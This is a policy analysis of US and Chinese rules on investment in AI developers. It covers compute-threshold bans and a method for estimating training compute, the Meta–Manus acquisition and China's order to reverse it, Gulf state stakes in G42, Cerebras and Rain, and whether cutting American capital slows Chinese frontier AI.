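|---|---|---|
| AI exclusively designed or intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Ban | Ban |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than 10²⁴ mainly on biological sequences | Ban | Ban |
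| Other AI trained with more than 10²³ FLOP | Report | Ban |
| Other AI designed partly for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Report | Ban |
| Other AI meant for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control | Report | Ban |
| Any other AI | No duty | Ban |

The Treasury's proposed rule would still apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). It would not be retroactive, according to Wiley Rein's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), so an American who already holds a lawful stake in a Chinese developer would not have to sell it because of the new ban.

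The countries of concern would be China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Act also named Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, but he is no longer in power, and the Treasury left the country off its list (Shalal, 2026, *US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions*).

Companies would find it harder to avoid the ban by moving abroad. The draft covers a business anywhere if a Chinese person can direct its management through votes, a contract or some other means. Coverage also depends on where a business does its main work, not just on where it has its official headquarters. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wants to avoid another case like that of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. The new test of control is harder to apply than a test of ownership, because investors can find out who holds the shares more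 easily than who can direct management.

American executives at foreign companies must already stay out of deals that would be illegal for an American. Under the draft, they would also have to personally notify the Treasury of any reportable deal they knowingly direct. This duty would matter little for AI, where no reportable deals would remain, but it would matter for chips. Investors would have to report deals with Chinese makers of many ordinary chips, and could not invest at all in makers of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. The draft would therefore affect the supply of compute in China as well as the companies that use it.

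The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026. It could still narrow the ban before it issues the final rule, which is due by 13 March 2027.

### Estimating a model's training compute

While the present rules last, an American who wants to invest in a Chinese developer needs to know how much compute its models took. Developers do not always publish this, but many publish two figures from which an investor can estimate it: the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in the model, and the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. The usual rule of thumb is:

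training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. To predict one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. It then works backwards through the network to find how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP.

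Suppose a Chinese company has trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 63 times the reporting threshold but below 10²⁵. If the company passes the tests of purpose, an American may currently invest in it and report the deal afterwards. If the company had used 24 trillion tokens, the total would have been just over 10²⁵ and the investment would be illegal. The proposal would make the investment illegal in either case.

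Another company has trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about a seventeenth of the reporting threshold. Eight of the chips assumed above could train such a model in nine days, so a university department could do it. An American who invests in the company does not currently have to tell the Treasury, unless the model has one of the listed purposes. The proposal would ban both this investment and the first one.

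The estimate will be too high if it counts all the parameters of a model that uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3 (2024) says that the model had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active for any one token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters are used in the computation, so the correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That puts one of the best-known Chinese models of its time in the band where the present rules require only a report. Counting all the parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well inside the ban.

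The formula can also underestimate compute. After the main training, developers often have a model attempt many problems and then train it on the results. Generating those attempts uses compute that is not reflected in the published number of training tokens. For a model close to a threshold, a careful investor would have to ask the developer for its records, and the developer might refuse or lie.

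### The case for a threshold and the case for a flat ban

A compute threshold focuses the restriction on the developers that matter most for frontier AI. Training compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but no company has reached the frontier without a great deal of it. A threshold also leaves Americans free to invest in other Chinese companies, such as one that makes software for sorting parcels. Investors can also check a compute figure more easily than a company's intentions.

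The present system of bans and reports also informs the government about new investments. The Treasury had received about 100 notifications by October 2026, covering both chips and AI. A flat ban would end reports of new AI investments, because the investments would be illegal. It would keep American money out of more companies, but the government would lose some of what Sastry and colleagues call visibility.

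Business groups have warned against widening the rules. In its comments on the 2024 draft, the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, said the United States should not copy China's system. USCBC (2024) says that system requires companies to get approval or notify the government before they invest abroad in a "loosely defined range of sensitive areas". The council asked the government to show restraint in any later expansion and to consult thoroughly first. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but a ban on funding any company that develops anything run by a model comes close to what the council feared.

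The main weakness of a threshold is that it goes out of date. If the largest training runs quadruple in compute every year, as they were doing in early 2024, a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would catch more and more models that are far from the frontier. Better algorithms would also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so some models below the limit would be more capable than those it was written to stop. The Treasury could keep revising the limit, but slowly. Congress gave it 450 days to write the new rules, and the largest runs would grow more than fivefold in that time if they quadrupled every year.

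Rhodium Group says the reason for the change is that the technology is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to pick out the advanced models. This is a good reason to revise a fixed number regularly, but not to set it at zero.

Supporters of a flat ban have a better argument, which is that a threshold depends on what a company has already trained, but investment funds what it will train next. A company founded to build a frontier model needs its first large investment before it has the chips to train one. At that point it may have only small models, and an American could fund it without having to report the deal. The advice and contacts cited as a concern in the 2023 order are also most valuable to a company at this stage. The proposal would bar Americans from investing in the company as soon as it began to develop any AI system.

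A flat ban is also easier to enforce. Officials would need to show only that a covered company develops AI, which many companies advertise. They would not need to prove how many tokens it used or whether its managers intended a military use. Some cases would still be disputed, such as a Chinese manufacturer that adapts someone else's model for its own factory. Under the present rules, developing a system includes substantively modifying its design, and it isn't clear how much adaptation counts as substantive.

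Most of the companies the proposal would newly put off limits are probably not candidates to build frontier AI. US rules already bar Americans from buying private stakes in developers that have trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The additions that matter for frontier AI are developers whose largest models used between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, such as DeepSeek at the time of V3, and start-ups that have not yet trained anything large. A ban starting at 10²³ FLOP would cover the first group and exempt small specialised firms, but it would miss the start-ups. A rule written for start-ups would have to depend on their plans, which are easy to hide and can change quickly. The choice is therefore partly about how many harmless investments the United States will give up to avoid having to judge a young company's plans.

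The Treasury may also have reasons unrelated to the frontier. A drone can run on a small model and still be useful to an army. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities as surely as transferred technology can. This supports restricting investment in drones and military robots, however much compute was used to train their models. It is a much weaker argument for restricting investment in a company that makes translation software, which the proposal treats the same way.

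### The European Union's recommendation

A ban on American investors leaves investors from other countries free to take their place. Rhodium Group expects the US government to respond by pressing its trading partners to align their own investment screening and export controls.

The European Union has moved more cautiously. In January 2025 the European Commission issued Recommendation 2025/63, which asked member states to review their companies' investments outside the Union in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. Biden's order covered the same three technologies, but the recommendation did not single out China, ban any investments or require the Commission to approve them. It asked member states to assess whether deals made since the start of 2021 had leaked sensitive technology or know-how. The review covered takeovers, joint ventures, new foreign operations, venture capital and transfers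 of assets such as intellectual property.

A recommendation is not binding in EU law, so its effect depended on how much national governments chose to do. The Commission asked them for a progress report by July 2025 and a full report by 30 June 2026, and put off deciding on further measures until after the review. The recommendation does not require a European venture fund to report or refuse a stake in a Chinese AI developer. However, US law already limits what an American partner in the fund may do.

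## What happened in the AI deals that governments reviewed?

Governments seldom explain their decisions on investments, so the public can follow only a few AI deals from investment to outcome. The best-documented case is Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Within a year, it drew an inquiry from the US Treasury under the outbound investment rules and an order from China under its foreign investment law. The other cases involve money from the Gulf states, and most of what is known about them comes from the companies.

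### Manus moves from Beijing to Singapore

Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company set up in April 2022, developed the early version of Manus, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers. A sister company in Singapore followed in about 2023. In March 2025 the firm released Manus to invited users as a general-purpose agent that could plan and carry out long tasks, such as market research or writing software. The agent ran on models from Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba and possibly others. The firm gave some of these models further training but did not train its own large models from scratch.

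In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and one of Benchmark's partners joined the board. Press reports valued Manus at about $500 million, a figure the company never confirmed. By early May the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the deal fell under the outbound rules, which were then four months old. According to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025), Benchmark's lawyers had advised that Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models, and so was not developing AI as the rules define it. They also said that Manus was not really a Chinese company, because its parent was a Cayman Islands company and its staff worked in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China.

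The first argument was plausible under a test based on training compute, since a firm that only adjusts existing models uses little compute of its own. But it did not settle whether Manus became the developer of a large model by further training someone else's very large model. The second argument was weaker, since registration in the Cayman Islands does not exempt a company that is based in China or at least half Chinese-owned. Benchmark had not notified the Treasury of the investment, and neither Benchmark nor the Treasury appears to have announced how the inquiry ended. The Treasury's draft of October 2026 would largely defeat both arguments, because it covers agent software and any business whose management a Chinese person can direct.

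In the summer of 2025, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its operations in China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and subscriptions worth more than $100 million a year.

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025. The parties never published a price, but *The Wall Street Journal* put it at more than $2 billion. Early backers had included Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG. A Meta spokesperson said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its services in China (Fortune, *Meta claims 'no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI'*, 2025). These assurances suited American law. CFIUS had no evident role when an American company bought a foreign one, and the outbound rules exempt an American who buys out all of a company's Chinese owners.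 But the Chinese government had most reason to dislike a complete exit of Chinese owners.

### China's order to reverse the purchase

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it and other departments would assess whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the authorities barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, as The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to reverse it. The deal had closed almost four months earlier, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations with its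 own.

The order rested on the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021, which give China a rough counterpart to CFIUS. The NDRC and the commerce ministry jointly lead the reviews. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that a foreign investor must file before it takes control of a business in any of many listed fields, including "key technologies" and important internet services. A stake below 50% counts as control if it brings material influence over the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. Officials have 15 business days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general one and 60 for a special one, which they can extend. They can then clear the deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it, and can order the parties to undo a prohibited deal that has already closed.

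O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls this the first reversal of a completed deal under the Measures. The law firm says the government chose this law over the others it had mentioned because export controls and data rules can stop technology or data from leaving China but do not let officials cancel a change of ownership. The competition authority could have called the deal in, but it would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons.

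It is less clear how a law on foreign investment in China could apply to an American company buying a Singaporean one. Chinese law defines foreign investment as activity in China that a foreign investor conducts "directly or indirectly". The order also referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project", without naming a company. The published order gave no reasons, and Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) conveys nearly all of its content in one sentence. Chambers infers that officials treated the early work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter, connected to China by the research done there. The parties could not appeal, because the law makes such decisions final.

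Lawyers have suggested what the missing reasons might be, and they disagree about at least one. Zhou thinks that transferring agent technology developed in China raised serious concerns under the export controls. Chambers points out that the relevant entry in the control list covers some speech and interaction technologies only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or for minority languages, and that no public evidence shows that the entry covers Manus's technology. Zhou's other suggested reasons include the movement of data and skilled staff, an apparent attempt to avoid regulation by moving abroad, and the gain to an American rival. The last two would fit a government that wanted to deter other start-ups from following Manus to Singapore.

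Chambers also argues that the parties probably had warning of the order. The Measures let parties consult officials, modify a deal or accept conditions during a review, so a prohibition usually follows failed talks. That may be how reviews usually work, but the public record does not show whether such talks took place here, or whether anyone offered Meta a way to keep part of the company.

### The separation, and who owns Manus now

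Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by mid-June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). At about the same time, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) relayed a report that HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent were taking part in a $2 billion buyback.

The separation reached users on 11 August, when Manus told some of them in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete the data they had generated since the day Meta bought the company. They could back up the data before 23 August and restore it from 25 August. Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements "in specific jurisdictions", which it did not name. That users could restore the same data suggests the aim was to remove what had accumulated under Meta's ownership, not to keep the content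 from Manus. On 1 September Manus announced that it was formally independent again and that its founders would continue to lead it.

Tencent was to become the largest shareholder in Manus, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund would together buy Meta's stake for roughly what Meta had paid. In October, Manus raised more than $500 million from a group led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, and the same three shareholders invested again. Deutscher (2026) notes in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* that the reported valuation was $4 billion, about twice the buyback price. The exact shareholdings are not public.

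If these figures are right, Meta roughly recovered its money, and the Chinese investors who had sold to it got back a company that had since grown quickly. Its annualised revenue had reached about $500 million by June. Some of that growth came from Meta's advertising system, according to a Chinese newspaper cited by 凤凰网.

The corporate structure also seems to be moving back to China. *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026) reports that Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, the parent company where the work began, announced the October round. In June, Manus was considering a joint venture registered in China, which could prepare it for a listing in Hong Kong, though AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) says the listing process will not begin before 2027.

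Manus's product changed much less than its ownership. A few days before the October announcement, the company released Manus 2.0, with new software for directing the underlying models. Manus says this uses 23% fewer tokens on some tasks. Meta stepped up work on its own agent and released it as Muse. China's order kept Manus's team and technology out of Meta's hands, but Meta could still compete in the market for agents. Manus had also never developed frontier models.

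### Later Chinese limits on foreign money

Three days before the order, Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported that Chinese agencies had told several private technology firms to reject American capital unless the government explicitly approved it. Quartz (2026) names Moonshot AI and StepFun, two developers of large models, among these firms. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was told it would need approval before existing shareholders sold stock to Americans.

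Deng's *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'* reports that an NDRC spokesman, Li Chao, later denied that the agency had ever required technology firms to refuse foreign investment. The denial does not quite contradict the earlier reports, because requiring firms to ask permission is different from requiring them to refuse. The guidance does not appear to be in any published rule, so outsiders cannot tell which companies it binds or how often officials grant permission.

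China has published new rules on money and people leaving the country. CNA's *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments* (2026) describes the rules announced in June as a sweeping legal framework for influencing flows of capital and personnel across China's borders. In October the NDRC issued revised measures on outbound investment, which were due to take effect on 1 December and replace the 2017 rules, according to Xinhua's *Китай ввел пересмотренные административные меры для внешних инвестиций* (2026). Both sets of rules could affect a founder who wants to follow Manus's route, because a Chinese company's transfer of capital or intellectual property to a sister company in Singapore may count as an outbound investment. Neither set governs an American fund that invests in a Beijing start-up.

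The United States proposes to stop its investors from buying private stakes in Chinese developers, and China reportedly wants to require its approval for any remaining American investment. Both policies push these developers towards domestic investors, as happened with Manus.

### G42, Cerebras and non-voting shares

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. American officials and members of Congress worried about its past links with Chinese companies, including the equipment maker Huawei. G42 was the main customer of Cerebras, a Californian company that makes very large AI chips. When Cerebras filed to sell shares to the public in September 2024, its prospectus showed that G42 provided 87% of the company's revenue in the first half of that year. G42 already owned a small stake in Cerebras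 and had agreed to buy another $335 million of shares.

Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS of the purchase. They then changed its terms so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and argued that this put the deal outside the committee's powers. The unresolved review delayed Cerebras's plans to go public. The company announced on 31 March 2025 that it had clearance, six months after publishing its prospectus. It withdrew that filing in October 2025, shortly after raising $1.1 billion privately.

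G42's loss of voting rights is the only concession made public. It made G42 more like a passive investor, but did little about its most obvious source of influence. As the customer behind most of Cerebras's revenue, G42 could affect what the company built without owning any shares, and a review of the share purchase does not change that. Export controls filled part of the gap, because Cerebras needed licences to ship its systems to the Emirates.

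### Microsoft's investment in G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. No screening law required a review, because the investor was American, the US programme for screening outbound investment did not yet exist, and the Emirates are not a country of concern.

The US government still had a large part in the deal, because G42 wanted American chips and needed licences to get them. Microsoft announced that the investment came with a binding agreement, developed in consultation with both governments, that committed the two companies to standards for developing and using AI securely and responsibly. *The New York Times* reported at the time that G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The full text of the agreement is not public. Microsoft is largely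 responsible for enforcing it, and told Reuters that it could take G42 to arbitration in London over a breach. In a CFIUS mitigation agreement, by contrast, the government is a party and can impose penalties.

Chips reached the Emirates slowly. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there under licences from the Biden administration. In September 2025 the Trump administration had licensed Microsoft to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100 has a little under a third of the peak 8-bit rate of its successor, the H100, so the two amounts total about 26,000 H100-equivalents. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Microsoft ships these chips for its own data centres, so it also decides who may use them.

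### Gulf state funds in frontier developers

MGX, which G42 and the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala founded in 2024, took part in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round that October. Two months later, MGX and Qatar's state fund joined a $6 billion round at xAI. Anthropic was more hesitant and reportedly ruled out Saudi money in early 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic. In July 2025 *Wired* published a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment after all, and acknowledged that this would enrich authoritarian governments. Qatar's fund invested in Anthropic's $13 billion round that September.

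Neither CFIUS nor the developers appear to have disclosed a review of any of these stakes. The stakes may have been passive ones outside the committee's powers. Because of CFIUS's confidentiality rules, outsiders cannot distinguish a stake it cleared from one it never examined. The public record therefore cannot show whether inbound screening has changed anything for frontier AI companies.

The link between investment and chips is easier to see. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would help run. In return, the Emirates committed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as their own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to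 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

Under this arrangement the American government uses export licences to attract Gulf capital. The licences carry conditions and officials can withhold the next batch of chips, so this need not be careless. But it gives the government an interest in approving the investments that CFIUS exists to scrutinise.

### A forced sale at Rain

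Governments have not always welcomed investment from the Gulf. In early 2022 Prosperity7, the venture capital arm of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million investment in Rain, a Californian start-up designing AI chips modelled loosely on the brain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also invested in Rain. According to *Wired*, OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they were available.

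Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that CFIUS had made Prosperity7 sell its shares in Rain, which an American venture capital firm bought. CFIUS published no explanation. Rain was developing hardware that a frontier developer hoped to use, so the most likely concern is that a foreign state's investor would gain access to chip designs, but this is a guess.

The public learns more when the president issues an order. The order against HieFo was public, and the Treasury described the risk in general terms. Officials feared that a Chinese owner would gain access to know-how about a type of optical chip and that supplies of those chips might go elsewhere.

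### The cases compared

| Deal | Reported sum | Legal basis | Timing | Public terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta buys Manus | Over $2 billion | China's security review | Order four months after closing; independence four months later | Full reversal |
| G42 buys shares in Cerebras | $335 million | CFIUS review | Clearance six months after the prospectus | Shares without votes |
| Microsoft invests in G42 | $1.5 billion | No investment review; export licences | Terms agreed before the investment | Security commitments, in outline only |
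| Prosperity7 invests in Rain | Part of a $25 million round | CFIUS review | Sale reported 21 months after the investment | Sale of the stake |
| HieFo buys chip assets | $2.9 million | Presidential order | Order 20 months after the purchase | Sale of the assets |

In three of the five cases, the governments intervened after the deal had closed. An order to sell can transfer shares to a new owner, but engineers and former shareholders keep what they have learned. Meta had Manus's technology and staff for four months before the order came, and deleting user data afterwards could not remove anything Meta had learned from them. Waiting for approval before closing avoids this problem, but Cerebras could not go public while it waited.

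Most of the known terms concern who may hold shares and what rights those shareholders have. Only the G42 agreement is known to deal with how a company operates, and it came out of negotiations over chips. None of the published terms requires a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to limit their training. CFIUS may have imposed stricter security conditions in agreements that remain confidential.

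There is little evidence that a review changed a developer's work. Manus kept its founders and product line. Cerebras kept making the same kind of chip and found other investors. G42 is the clearest exception, since it gave up Chinese equipment and accepted American security rules in exchange for access to American technology.

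## Does restricting investment change who develops frontier AI?

The reviewed deals show little effect on the developers involved, but a rule can also deter deals. An investor who expects a ban or a long review may not make an offer, which leaves no case to study. The US outbound rules hold back Chinese frontier AI only if they cut the money that reaches Chinese developers, the developers cannot replace it, and the shortage then slows their work. American investment in Chinese start-ups has clearly fallen, but it is much harder to show that the rules caused the drop or that the drop held back any frontier developer.

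### American money in Chinese AI

Before the rules, American investors were a sizeable minority in Chinese AI. Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, records 167 of them taking part in 401 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, or 17% of all such investments. The rounds they joined raised $40.2 billion, which was 37% of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised in total. That $40.2 billion includes money from other investors in the same rounds, so 37% is an upper limit on the American share, and the actual share is unknown.

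By simple division, rounds with an American investor averaged about $100 million and the others about $37 million. American investors may have helped companies raise more, or they may have invested in companies that were already popular.

There seems to be no comparable count for the period since the rules took effect in January 2025. PitchBook's *中国AI市场的资本流向*, a note on capital flows in China's AI market, finds that foreign participation has declined while domestic companies and state-linked funds have become more important. The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country’s AI Prowess Rises* reports that American venture capitalists have sharply cut their investments in Chinese start-ups in recent years.

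The decline has several possible causes. PitchBook mentions slower growth in China, tighter global liquidity and geopolitical tension. Some American investors also left before any rule applied. Sequoia Capital announced in June 2023 that it would split off its Chinese arm, now HSG, two months before President Biden signed the outbound order. It may have done so because it expected the order, and a comparison of the years before and after 2025 would miss that effect. Skadden did not expect the COINS Act to have a major impact on investment flows, but it wrote that nine months before the Treasury proposed its near-total ban on AI investment.

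### What 100 notifications can show

The US Treasury received its roughly 100 notifications over about 21 months, or about 57 a year, from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. The 401 investments Crunchbase recorded over seven years also average about 57 a year, but this is a coincidence and doesn't show that the rules changed nothing. The notifications include investments in chip companies and exclude those in AI companies whose work falls below the reporting tests. They also exclude banned deals, except any reported by mistake.

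The number of notifications would be hard to interpret whatever it was. A hundred could mean that investors are complying and still investing, or that most dropped their plans and only these went ahead. The count also leaves out anyone who ignored the duty to notify. The Treasury says it has been monitoring investments that were potentially prohibited or that nobody reported, but it doesn't say how many there were. There is also no earlier figure for comparison, because investors had no duty to notify before 2025.

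An analyst would need the size of each investment and an estimate of what Americans would have invested without the rules to judge their effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that the COINS Act requires a report to Congress by June 2027 on enforcement actions and other aspects of the programme. That report may include the size of each investment, but no official record can show what Americans would have invested otherwise.

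### Who pays for Chinese frontier developers

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, grew without outside investors, so it had no American funding for the outbound investment rules to cut off. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

DeepSeek sought outside money for the first time in 2026. Caixin's *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* reports a valuation of about 300 billion yuan ($45 billion) and lists DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, state-backed funds and the national social security fund among the potential investors. Several market participants told Caixin that the round was closed to foreigners. China's national AI investment fund was also in talks to join, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026).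 By September, DeepSeek was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai at a reported valuation of $74 billion.

Other start-ups rely on China's large technology groups. WireScreen's *China and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which traces ownership through layers of holding companies, finds that Tencent has invested in all five of the leading start-ups and Alibaba in three. Both groups also develop frontier models, so they are funding their competitors, much as Amazon and Google do in the United States.

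The table shows the main known sources of money for six developers, with Rhodium Group's estimates of their annual recurring revenue as China Money Network relays them. (Annual recurring revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied up to a year.)

| Developer | Main known sources of money | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Its other businesses | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | Its other businesses, shares and loans | $2.4 billion |
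| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Stock market listing; Tencent | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Tencent; state-backed funds | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | Stock market listing; Alibaba, with 12.6% of the shares; Tencent | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer; from 2026, outside investors in China | $0.5 billion |

Chinese state money has spread widely. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reported in May 2026 that funds linked to the Beijing and Shanghai governments had become shareholders of Moonshot. WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies. Over the past decade, government venture funds invested $912 billion in strategic industries, including AI, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. State-backed investors also supply a growing share of the capital in private funds. A partner at the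 investment bank Lighthouse Capital, quoted in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, said they contributed 41% of the capital in funds that invest in yuan in 2023, up from 20% in 2014.

There is some evidence that state funds step in when private investors retreat. In *Coming to the Rescue*, Chen, Gong and Li (2022) compared Chinese industries that were more and less exposed to the trade war with the United States. Independent venture funds invested less in the exposed industries, partly because start-ups there had become harder to sell or take public. Government funds did not cut back, and they gave more follow-on money to exposed start-ups with a strong technology focus. Tariffs differ from an investment ban, but state funds would probably respond to a ban in a similar way.

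Even so, Chinese developers are short of money. DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" (Stan, *China's AI financing gap*, 2026). In 2025, private investors put $12.4 billion into AI in China and $285.9 billion into AI in the United States. Anthropic alone has since raised more than $80 billion by going public, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026).

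The large groups are under financial strain too. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) forecasts that thirteen Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure this year, about double last year's total but only 15% to 20% of the American level. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over in 2025 after running costs and investment, but in the first half of 2026 they spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in. Rhodium Group expects the state to keep directing its most aggressive support to chips rather than model developers, which leaves the developers dependent on the stock market. Shanghai's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell 43% between late July and late November.

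Without the rules, American investors might have added about $7.3 billion toward this shortage in 2025. This assumes that none of that year's $12.4 billion was American, and that Americans would otherwise have supplied 37% of the total, the historical maximum. China would still have had less than $20 billion in private AI investment, or about 7% of the American figure. The extra money would equal about 5% of what the thirteen companies plan to spend this year. A share of it could matter a good deal to a start-up that earns $1 billion a year or less, but it would not pay for a computing budget like OpenAI's.

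The rules may come to matter more than they did at first. Arnold (2021) told a congressional commission that capital, and American capital in particular, was not a limiting factor for China's technology industry. Five years later, Logan Wright, a co-author of Rhodium Group's study, expects finance to be "probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. If Wright is right, closing off even a modest source of money will hurt more in 2027 than it would have in 2021. Part of the effect would come from China's own restrictions, since Chinese officials have reportedly told some developers not to accept American money without approval.

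### A shortage of chips

Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, and the gap could reach nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). A lack of chips explains this gap at least as well as a lack of investors. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about a fifth of Google's share, though they could also rent some abroad.

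Tencent had money, so its spending is a useful test of whether chips were the limit. Its capital expenditure fell gradually in 2025, which Rhodium Group attributes to difficulty in obtaining AI chips. In 2026 the Chinese chip maker SMIC supplied more chips, some Nvidia chips became easier to buy, and spending across the industry rose sharply, as one would expect if chips had been the limit for the large companies. DeepSeek's founder describes a different limit, but for a start-up the two are hard to separate, because scarce chips cost more to rent and the same budget then buys less training compute.

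American policy has also moved towards restricting compute directly. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule against renting data centres abroad that are full of Nvidia hardware, a common way around the chip controls. Tencent and Alibaba warned that the new curbs would slow their AI growth. American developers have also been acting against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* links the threat to Chinese developers to these measures, which do not concern who owns the developers' shares.

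The developers also did not visibly scale back after the outbound rules took effect. In June 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) described Chinese companies building larger models than before, with strong support from investors. They might have built even larger ones with American money.

### Contacts, expertise and credibility

Supporters of the rules can accept all this and still argue that the main aim is to withhold the advice, contacts and reputation that come with an American investor, rather than the money. Arnold thought Chinese technology firms depended more on foreign inputs such as expertise than on foreign capital. Luong (2024) recommended a carefully scoped programme to keep both American capital and these intangible benefits from helping Chinese military AI. The Crunchbase data fit the argument, because 91% of the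 American investments came at the venture capital stages, when advice is most useful.

DeepSeek doesn't fit this view well. It produced one of the strongest Chinese models of its time without backing from any venture capitalist, American or otherwise. Its success shows that a developer can get close to the frontier without foreign backers, though one company is not enough to show that investors' advice is useless.

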